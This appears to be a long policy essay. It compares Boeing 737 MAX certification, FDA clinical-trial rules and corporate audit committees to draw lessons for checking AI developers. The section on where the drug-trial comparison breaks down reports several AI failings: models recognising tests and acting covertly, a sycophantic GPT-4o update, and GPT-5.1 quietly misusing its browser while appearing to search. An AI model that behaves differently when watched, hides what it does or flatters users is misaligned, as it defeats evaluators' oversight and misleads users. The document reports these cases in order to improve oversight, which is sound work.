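Aircraft engineers rate each failure by how bad its effects could be, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The response time assumed in federal guidelines is four seconds. The "major" rating allowed Boeing to design MCAS to rely on one sensor.

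Boeing's analysis found that it could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. One of its test pilots had taken longer than that in a simulator in 2012. One slow response does not show how most pilots would react, but airline pilots were unlikely to do better than a test pilot, especially when most did not know MCAS existed. Boeing should have tested the assumption again after that result. After the first crash, Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that it had run several tests only on the weaker, earlier version of MCAS.

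On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On the plane's previous flight, the crew had survived the same fault because an extra pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches to use. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people. The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

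### Where the engineers' concerns stopped

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced what Boeing's delegated engineers knew about MCAS and a related warning light.

| Date | What delegated engineers knew or asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Colleagues feared that calling MCAS a "new function" would bring more certification work and pilot training | One engineer agreed to the plan to describe it outside Boeing as part of an existing system; the committee found no sign that he told the FAA |
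| 2015 | One asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS misfire | Colleagues largely dismissed the question; nobody passed it to the FAA |
| 2015 to 2018 | Four knew that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond | The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2016 | One asked whether pilots could cope with repeated activations | Boeing found "no real requirement violation" and made small changes; nobody told the FAA |
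| 2017 | One knew that a warning light for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | He did not tell the FAA, and Boeing kept delivering the planes |

The questions from 2015 and 2016 were the right ones, because both crashes began with a bad sensor and repeated MCAS activations. Boeing colleagues working to the same schedule answered them. In most of these cases, the engineers also had no duty to tell the FAA, so they could follow the rules and still leave the agency unaware of the danger. A draft FAA review after the first crash concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules in what it told the agency about MCAS.

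Boeing disputes part of this account. Its lawyer told the committee that the 2013 meeting ended with a decision to keep the name MCAS. But the record of that meeting shows that staff planned to use the name internally and describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the older system.

The FAA also failed to share information between its own offices. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Test pilots in another FAA office had learned of it because it affected their flights, but they did not tell their colleagues.

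Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is often prosecutorial, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reviewed the certification at the request of the transportation secretary and members of Congress. Its February 2021 report found that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's delegated employees, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the report's conclusion that "much work remains".

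Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. If they were right, Boeing was still trying to shape the tests it had to pass after two crashes.

### How many felt pressure

In November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers about "undue pressure". Of the more than 520 who took part, 39% said they had perceived it, and 80% of that group had encountered it more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, responded that 97% understood how to report pressure, but knowing how to report it helps little if many engineers are afraid to do so.

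Only about a third of the engineers responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But 39% of the 520 respondents is about 200 people. Even if nobody else had felt pressure, that would be about 14% of the unit's 1,500 members.

FAA staff reported pressure from industry too. A survey for the agency in 2019 and 2020 went to all 7,147 employees of its aviation safety organisation, and 1,814 replied. Among those in the aircraft certification service, 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But 71% of all respondents believed their immediate manager supported safety, so most of the distrust was apparently directed at more senior managers.

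A case from Boeing's 787 suggests why. A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the plane's lithium batteries in a steel container. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which chose not to use one. The FAA grounded the 787 in January 2013, after batteries on two planes caught fire or emitted smoke, and later required a steel container.

### The case for delegation

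Replacing the delegated engineers with civil servants would be very hard. Hiring even half as many engineers as Boeing's unit had would have made the FAA's Boeing office about 17 times larger, and most of the qualified candidates would have come from the industry. The civil servants would also know less about each new design than the people working on it.

Defenders of delegation also point to the safety record. The FAA reported in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years, and US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Delegation was in use throughout, so it is at least compatible with very safe flying.

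These figures are weaker evidence about the system that began in 2005, because much of the improvement came earlier. They also reflect pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance. They exclude both crashes of the MAX, which the FAA had certified, because foreign airlines were flying the planes. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the acting head of the FAA was still telling other regulators that there had been "one fatality in 10 years".

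The record therefore supports using manufacturers' engineers, but not letting the manufacturer choose them and control their contact with the regulator.

### What Congress changed, and what Boeing has regained

The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but moved several powers back to the FAA. The agency now approves and can remove the engineers who act for it, according to a summary from Senator Cantwell's office. It cannot delegate work on safety-critical features such as flight controls until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. That rule addresses the MCAS mistake, because Boeing's hazard rating depended on such an assumption.

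Staffing limits still shaped the law. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA may let a company appoint an engineer conditionally for up to 30 days while the agency considers the application, if the company has systems to keep the engineer's decisions reliable.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that the Act also makes it unlawful to put undue pressure on delegated engineers or give them conflicting work. Supervisors who break this rule face civil penalties, and the FAA must appoint safety advisers to keep in touch with the engineers, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. A manufacturer may not forbid its engineers to contact the agency.

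The law also required a review of Boeing by an expert panel. In February 2024, the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegated engineers, which reduced the opportunities for interference. But the panel warned that managers could still retaliate against these engineers through salaries and the rankings used to decide layoffs. Employees also doubted that they could report problems without consequences.

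The FAA had meanwhile taken back Boeing's right to issue the certificate that each finished plane needs before delivery, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA grounded similar planes and capped MAX production at 38 a month.

Boeing has since regained part of its authority. The FAA renewed its wider delegation for three years from June 2025, so Boeing's engineers still do certification work on its designs in 2026. From late September 2025, Boeing could again issue certificates for some finished MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. This meant the FAA could compare the two sets of inspections, much as the back-checks in Gujarat tested auditors' readings. In October 2025, the FAA also raised the production cap to 42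 MAX aircraft a month.

### Designing an AI company's checking team

The accord leaves each AI company to decide who can appoint and dismiss members of its internal checking team. If the executive responsible for launching models has those powers, the team will be in much the same position as Boeing's delegated engineers, but with no regulator like the FAA to answer to.

The board committee that the accord requires is the best available substitute for the FAA in approving and removing inspectors. It should appoint the head of the team, and management should need its consent to dismiss any member. A departing member could also speak privately to the committee and the external auditor. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, an arrangement like this would have let someone outside management hear both sides.

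The 2024 panel warned about pay as well as layoffs, so protection from dismissal would not be enough. Boeing gave the MAX's chief project engineer stock options after the first flight to thank him for keeping to schedule. Frontier developers pay many employees partly in shares, so a checker who delays a model could reduce the value of her own shares. The committee could set the team's pay, give more of it in cash and avoid tying bonuses to release dates. It could not remove the conflict entirely, because most experienced candidates from inside the company would already own shares.

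The accord has the internal auditors report to the board committee, which is better than reporting only to the product's managers. But an annual summary could easily omit a concern that colleagues had talked someone out of. The team should keep a record of every serious concern, including those it dismissed, and let the external auditor read it. At Boeing, an auditor with such a record would have found the questions about the single sensor and the repeated activations.

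The team should report some facts to the committee and the auditor whether or not it thinks they matter. Suppose a developer's safety case assumes that staff will respond to an alert about a misbehaving agent within ten minutes, but in an internal drill they take two hours. This is comparable to the test pilot's ten seconds, and the team should report it without having to decide whether a rule requires it. The same duty should apply when a developer gives a model new tools or further training after the team has checked it, since Boeing made MCAS more powerful after much of the early analysis was done.

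A direct line to an outside authority is harder to arrange. The team could take a concern to the external auditor without management's permission, but the company hires the auditor. It could also go to the government's testers at CAISI, but they can't block a release. Whoever receives the concern must also be obliged to answer. After the second crash, Ed Pierson, a former manager at the MAX factory, and his lawyers sent the FAA's administrator three letters about production problems. The agency took five months to arrange an interview, and did so only after members of Congress intervened.

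Another advantage in aviation is that the FAA can ground a plane, as it did with the MAX for 20 months. But the FAA left the MAX flying after the first crash, and grounded it after the second only once China, the European Union and Canada had acted, so the power did little good until the agency understood the danger. A team checking AI models might understand a danger much sooner, but no federal agency has a similar power to take an unsafe model out of use.

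## What do drug trials show about fixing the test in advance?

Drug companies test their own products, as AI developers do. In the United States, the maker of a new drug pays for its clinical trials, designs them and usually runs them, but it cannot sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Because the FDA can refuse approval, it can also set rules for how companies run their trials. A company must make most choices about a trial before anyone knows the results, and other people check its work afterwards.

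### What the company settles first

A trial's protocol, or written plan, names a primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the drug worked. Suppose researchers compare a useless drug with a placebo on 20 unrelated outcomes, using a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. The probability that at least one outcome looks positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a company that could choose its primary endpoint after seeing the results could usually claim that the drug worked.

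Checking the results early creates a similar problem. Researchers who look at the data five times and stop at the first positive result have about a 14% chance of a false success instead of 5%. The protocol therefore also fixes when anyone will look at the data and how strong the evidence must be to stop the trial early.

Since 2007, US law has required companies to list most drug trials and their endpoints in a public register and to post the results there, normally within a year of finishing. In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large government-funded trials of heart disease treatments. Before 2000, when researchers did not register their endpoints, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 after 2000, when researchers did register them. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because treatments may also have become harder to improve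 on.

Registration does little if nobody compares the register with what researchers publish. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared the two for 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the 4,209 trials whose results were due. The government had not fined any of the late sponsors.

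Most large trials are blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the new drug, so their hopes cannot affect what they report. After the trial, the company gives the FDA each patient's data as well as its own summary, and the agency's statisticians rerun the main analyses.

In 2008, Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues showed that the FDA had seen many antidepressant trial results that doctors reading journals had not. Companies had submitted 74 studies of 12 antidepressants to the FDA, which judged 38 of them positive. Journals published all but one of those 38. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective. About 94% of the published studies seemed positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the studies positive.

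### The committee that sees the results early

The FDA recommends a data monitoring committee for trials that compare rates of death or serious illness. The committee is a small group of experts, usually doctors and at least one statistician, who review the results during the trial and can advise the company to stop it. Under the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its figures should normally see how the two groups of patients compare. The company gets an "open" report on matters such as recruitment and drop-outs.

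Keeping interim results from the company makes its later decisions easier to trust. A company may have a good scientific reason to change an endpoint halfway through a trial, for example because another study has discredited it. But if its managers have seen the interim results, nobody can be sure that they made the change for that reason.

The committee for RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, applied the same rule to the government. The UK medicines regulator asked it several times to suspend recruitment or hand over unblinded data on deaths. According to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, the committee's principle was not to disclose such data, because regulators can review a trial more objectively if they did not help monitor it.

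Data monitoring committees are weaker checks than they sound, because the company usually appoints the members and can reject their advice. FDA rules require a committee only for some emergency research on patients who can't give consent. The FDA's nonbinding 2006 guidance advises companies not to appoint the trial's own investigators or people with serious financial conflicts, and warns that experts with strong views on the treatment may not be objective. The FDA published a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), but it was not in effect as of July 2026.

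### Vioxx and the missing heart attacks

In 1999 the drug company Merck was testing whether its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. The trial, named VIGOR, had about 8,000 patients and a five-member monitoring committee. By 1 November, 79 of the roughly 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen, according to *Timeline* (2007). In its minutes, the committee called the trends "disconcerting" but noted that the numbers were small, and it voted to continue the trial.

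If the two drugs had been equally safe, chance would have produced a gap that wide in fewer than one trial in 1,000. The committee was right to want strong evidence, because it was watching several outcomes, but this evidence was strong. Its better argument for continuing was that it couldn't tell whether Vioxx was harming people's hearts or naproxen was protecting them. A placebo group would have settled the question, but the trial didn't have one. Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University replied that there was no evidence that naproxen protected the heart.

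*Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue* (2006) quotes from an NPR investigation of the committee. Its chairman, Michael Weinblatt, and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the post. A Merck employee attended the committee's private deliberations and wrote the minutes. In December the committee asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible, but Merck said it wanted to wait. When Weinblatt insisted, Merck proposed counting only cases reported up to a month before the trial ended, and he agreed.

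Merck counted stomach problems for about a month longer than heart problems. The earlier cutoff for heart problems left three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients out of the published paper. Soon after agreeing to that cutoff, Weinblatt signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. He told NPR that he had always used his independent medical judgement and that the committee had finished its task by the time he signed. Merck's lawyer said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion.

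The conflicts of interest were serious, but the lack of a plan may have mattered as much. VIGOR's original design included no analysis of heart problems, so Merck and the chairman were negotiating the cut-off after a worrying pattern had appeared. The committee also had no cardiologist to assess the heart problems when they appeared. Its members were rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, which a defender of Merck, responding to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, fairly calls a fitting line-up for a study of the stomach.

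A regulator with the raw data can still be slow to act on it. The FDA received the results in June 2000, but the warning on the drug's label did not change until April 2002.

Monitoring did work in a later trial, which compared Vioxx with a placebo for preventing growths in the colon. Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that the trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping it because of an increase in heart problems, and that Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. But another Vioxx trial had no monitoring committee. Psaty (2008) reports that this emerged only in December 2001, when the FDA questioned the trial's safety data.

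### Why sponsors still get better results

Company-funded studies still tend to favour the company's products, even with these rules in place. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on this for Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The ratios below compare company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. A ratio above 1 means the result was more common in company-funded studies.

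| What the studies had | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

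If half of the other studies had found that the product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of company-funded studies did. The evidence on harms is too limited to support a conclusion. Company-funded studies were better blinded and no worse on the other standard checks, so sloppy methods do not explain their results. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks miss a bias in these studies.

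Sponsors' drugs may do well in trials partly because companies are good at choosing which drugs to test, but companies also choose what to test them against. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them. The drugs could not all have been better than one another, but the choice of dose can favor the sponsor's drug. A rival drug will look ineffective if the dose is too low and cause more side effects if it is too high, even if the company follows its protocol exactly.

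*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found the same tendency more recently. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol did not noticeably change this. Fixing a test in advance stops a company from changing it after seeing the results, but the company can still choose a test that is easy to pass.

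### Fees that companies have to pay

Since 1992 drug companies have also paid part of the cost of the FDA's reviews. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit most new drugs, whether or not the FDA approves them. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months. Fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The industry's share has grown since.

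That year Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely to prove dangerous. The FDA found mistakes in their data, but in the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline still later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. Reviewers in a hurry may have approved drugs despite unanswered questions, though difficult drugs may also take longer to review.

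Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found errors in its data too. After correcting them and allowing for other plausible causes, they found no statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he was defending his own agency's record, but the case against the deadlines is clearly weaker than the first study suggested.

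The law sets the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, whereas an AI developer chooses to pay its evaluator. A drug company can't take its application to a more lenient agency, and the FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the application. The industry exerts its influence by bargaining over review targets every five years, when Congress has to renew the fees. A compulsory levy to fund AI evaluators would need to keep the length of the tests out of any such bargaining.

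AI developers largely set the timetable themselves. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release, but got four. The voluntary AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, the kind of late change a drug company would have to explain.

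### Stating the AI test in advance

Some AI developers already publish danger thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promised to have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. The framework thus set a threshold and a response, but not yet an endpoint, because it doesn't specify which test to use or how much help counts as "meaningful".

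Developers can also change their thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security part of its stricter "ASL-3" standard about a week before first applying that standard to a model. The standard no longer required protection against some insiders who might steal the model. The change may have been reasonable, but a drug company that amended an endpoint so late would have to justify it to the FDA, and the trial register would show both the old and new versions.

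The size of the test also needs to be fixed in advance, because AI developers have a temptation to make it too small, which drug companies mostly lack. Suppose a developer asks 50 novices to plan a dangerous experiment with the model's help and 50 others to do it with only a search engine, and will treat the model as dangerous if the first group does significantly better. If the model raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, this test will miss the difference about four times in five. Detecting it four times in five would take nearly 300 people in each group. A drug company that ran too small a trial would probably fail to prove that its drug worked, whereas the AI developer would probably be able to treat its model as not dangerous.

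The FDA dealt with this problem in 2008, when it asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show, with 95% confidence, that the drug did not raise the risk of heart problems by more than 80%. A small trial could not pass, because its margin of error was too wide. A safety standard could likewise require an AI developer to show that any help its model gives an attacker is below a stated amount.

An outside committee could also watch results during training. The closest existing arrangement is METR's access to records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Engineers need to see how training is going, so the committee could not be the only one with access to results. But it could keep its own held-out tests, run them at agreed pauses and tell the developer only whether to continue. If the model failed, the developer would need some details to fix it, and the committee would then need new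 tests.

Publishing failed tests is simpler. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for what their reports include, and developers often explain little in their own reports about how they reached their results. If developers had to register each planned test, outsiders could count how many never led to a published result. A developer could report that a model gave useful advice on a weapon without printing the advice. Developers should also publish tests that broke down or were inconclusive. Otherwise, they could discard an unwelcome result by calling the test faulty.

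### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug trials can count deaths and heart attacks, but AI evaluators mostly measure stand-ins for the harm they care about, such as scores on virology exam questions. They disagree about which stand-ins are good, and registering a poor one in advance does not improve it. Statistical tests are also uncommon. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used such tests to compare models.

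A fixed list of tests will also miss problems that nobody thought to list. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway. Drug researchers record every illness that patients report, including those unrelated to the endpoint, and AI evaluators similarly need time to explore without a script.

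Developers also keep changing their models and connecting them to new tools, whereas a drug's chemical makeup stays the same. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. A test report should therefore specify the exact version it covers and the changes that would require a new test.

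AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and this is the hardest difference from drug trials to deal with. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this explained part of the improvement.

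According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less pessimistic. He told NPR that it is very hard to know what results mean outside the test setting, but that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

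Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise. In late 2025 OpenAI described replaying past ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed, and having a new model write the replies. This revealed a habit in GPT-5.1 that nobody had been looking for: the model used its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The method works best for finding faults that occur in ordinary conversations. A test of whether a model would sabotage its developer has to give the model a chance to do so, and such chances are so rare in real use that the model may well recognise one as a likely test.

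## What makes a board committee a check on management?

A failed safety test stops a release only if somebody with authority over the company acts on it. Directors have that authority. Unlike outside auditors, they can dismiss the chief executive, order managers to hold back a product and demand any document the company has.

A board committee has these powers only if the full board grants them. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, lets a board delegate nearly all its authority to a committee, and the committee's charter sets out how much. If the charter lets the committee only "review" and "recommend", the committee has to persuade the rest of the board to act, and the chief executive usually has a seat there. The White House accord does not specify whether its board committee can hold back a model.

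### What the law gives an audit committee

The audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts, is the best-developed model. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers often chose the auditor and the committee approved their choice. The Act made the audit committee of a listed company directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, who now reports to the committee. The company must also pay for any lawyers and other advisers the committee decides it needs, so managers cannot block an inquiry by withholding money. The committee must give employees a way to report accounting concerns anonymously.

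New York Stock Exchange rules require an audit committee to have at least three members, all of whom can read accounts. The committee must regularly meet the outside auditor and the company's internal auditors without managers present, so an auditor can tell it, for example, that the finance chief has refused to hand over a file.

Every member must be an independent director. The exchange's main tests look for these ties:

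| Tie | A director is not independent if |
|---|---|
| Employment | The director worked for the company in the past three years, or a close relative was an executive there |
| Pay | The director or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company, apart from board fees, in any 12 months of the past three years |
| The auditor | The director works for the company's audit firm, or worked on the company's audit in the past three years |
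| Business | The director's employer did business with the company, in any of the past three years, worth more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater |

Sarbanes-Oxley bars audit committee members from taking any consulting or advisory fee from the company. Even if a director passes the independence tests, the board must also find that the director has no other material relationship with the company.

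Even so, the tests allow large business ties. The 2% limit is measured against the revenue of the director's employer, so an executive of a cloud provider with $200 billion in revenue could pass the business test as a director of an AI developer that buys $4 billion of computing power from that provider each year.

The exchange also does not rule out a director as independent just for owning shares, even a large number of them. That makes some sense for a committee that oversees the accounts, because the rules mainly protect shareholders from managers. But managers and shareholders may both want to release a risky model if a delay would cut the share price, and a director with $5 million in shares has the same interest. A safety committee therefore needs a stricter test that covers shareholdings and ties to the company's big investors and suppliers.

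### Do audit committees improve the accounts?

In 1996 Mark Beasley compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that had not. The fraudulent companies had a smaller share of outside directors on their boards, but having an audit committee made no significant difference to the likelihood of fraud. Who sits on a committee seems to matter more than whether a company has one.

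For a 2002 paper, April Klein measured "abnormal accruals" at large American companies in the early 1990s. These are accounting adjustments that a company's business does not explain, and they often indicate manipulated earnings. Companies whose audit committees were more independent had smaller abnormal accruals. The difference was clearest between committees with and without a majority of independent members, and she found no significant further benefit when every member was independent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed the same year, still required every audit committee member to be independent.

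Expertise may matter at least as much as independence. In 2005 Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared 159 companies that had to correct their published earnings with 159 that did not. The independence of the board and the audit committee made no difference to the odds of a correction. But corrections were less common at companies where an independent director on the board or committee had a background in finance.

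In 2003, Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal studied whether companies dismissed auditors who had warned that the company might fail, a question closer to the accord's concerns. These auditors were more likely to keep their jobs if the audit committee was more independent and its members had more governance experience and owned fewer shares. An AI evaluator that reports a dangerous model would need the same protection from dismissal.

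None of these researchers could assign directors to companies at random, and honest managers may be more willing to appoint independent directors. Changing the law did not fully change practice. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed experienced auditors for a 2010 paper. The auditors said that committees had become more active and better informed since Sarbanes-Oxley, but that managers often still drove the hiring and firing of auditors.

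Enron's audit committee had strong credentials. Its chairman was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school, and its members included a former head of the federal agency that regulates futures trading. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2002 that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had told the audit committee in 1999 that some of the company's accounting was high-risk. The audit committee did not object or ask for a second opinion. Its meetings usually lasted only an hour or two, though Enron was one of the most complicated companies in the country.

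Some members also had ties to Enron. One had a consulting contract worth $72,000 a year, and another ran a cancer centre that received donations from Enron and its chairman. Sarbanes-Oxley would now forbid the contract, but it does not ban donations to a director's institution.

### What Delaware courts expect of directors

A shareholder who believes directors have harmed a company can sue them on its behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company. These lawsuits have produced the main legal standard for how closely directors must watch for danger.

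The standard comes from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). Caremark, a healthcare company with about 7,000 employees, had paid doctors who sent it patients, and federal law forbids paying for referrals of patients on government health programmes. One indictment alleged that Caremark had paid one doctor more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone. The company paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise its employees.

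The two sides settled, and William Allen, the judge who reviewed the settlement, saw a "very low probability" that the directors had breached their duty. The directors had an ethics committee and an internal audit plan, and lawyers had advised them that the contracts were legal. In February 1993, 18 months before the first indictment, the committee had also received a report from the accounting firm Price Waterhouse that found no material weakness in Caremark's controls. The settlement mainly required governance changes, including a new compliance committee.

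Allen's opinion became famous for stating that directors have a duty to try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them important information. They become liable for harm they did not know about only after a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. The Delaware Supreme Court quoted those words when it adopted the standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors act in bad faith if they never set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then deliberately ignore it. Many company charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware does not allow a charter to excuse bad faith.

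For years, shareholders almost never got past the first stage of such a case. Then, in 2015, an outbreak of listeria bacteria at the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) allowed a shareholder's claim against the company's directors to proceed. At that stage, the court had to take the shareholder's factual allegations as true.

Inspectors had been finding problems in Blue Bell's plants since 2009. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule about which reports had to reach it. The company's laboratory reported positive results on 20 and 24 January 2014, but the minutes of a board meeting on 29 January do not mention them. In September a manager told the directors that an outside sanitation audit "went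 well", but management did not tell them about the repeated positive tests.

The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, government inspections and outside audits, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, answered that following routine regulations does not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. He also gave the briefings little weight, because managers at any company will mention operations at a board meeting. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort to keep themselves informed about it.

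Boeing was much larger than Blue Bell, but the allegations about its board were similar. In September 2021, Morgan Zurn, a Delaware judge, let shareholders sue the directors over the 737 MAX. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but did not regularly consider safety, and the full board had no standing agenda item for it. Managers decided when to raise it, and there was no set process for passing staff complaints to the directors.

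The directors did not hold a call about the first crash until nearly four weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to postpone their own investigation until the authorities had finished theirs. The second crash came the following month. Zurn found that the shareholders had made a case on both kinds of failure, because the board had no safety reporting system before the first crash and then ignored the warning from that crash.

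Neither ruling decided whether a safety system was good. Strine cited with approval an earlier decision that dismissed a similar case against the directors of General Motors, after defective cars had killed people. That case failed because the board had a system for reporting risks, and shareholders argued only that it should have been better. Directors of an AI company could therefore probably satisfy much of this duty with a safety committee that met every quarter and received mediocre reports. A court is most likely to act when a board has made no effort or has plainly ignored a warning.

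*Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) describes a resurgence of oversight lawsuits and a series of 2023 rulings that made it easier to hold individual decision-makers accountable. One of those rulings, in a case involving McDonald's, extended directors' duty of oversight to executives within their own areas. Under that ruling, a chief safety officer who hid serious warnings from the board could be sued as well as fired.

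Shareholders may now find such cases harder to build. The Blue Bell case relied heavily on board minutes, and the Boeing case also drew on directors' emails. Under a 2025 Delaware law, shareholders preparing to sue can normally inspect only formal records, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board.

### What Boeing agreed to change

Boeing's directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million. Lieff Cabraser, a plaintiffs' law firm, calls it the largest cash settlement of a Caremark claim in a Delaware court. The directors were fully insured, and their insurers paid the money to Boeing, according to ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement*. The crashes had cost the company more than $20 billion by then, according to Bloomberg's *D&O policy responds to Boeing's 737 Max settlement* (2021). The settlement therefore returned at most about 1.2% of the loss, before lawyers' fees.

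Insurance covered the payment, so the changes the settlement required probably had more effect than its cost. Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise within a year and to have at least three directors with similar qualifications, Bloomberg reports. It also had to write into its by-laws that the chief executive and chair would be different people, so that no chief executive could run the meetings where the board judges the chief executive's work.

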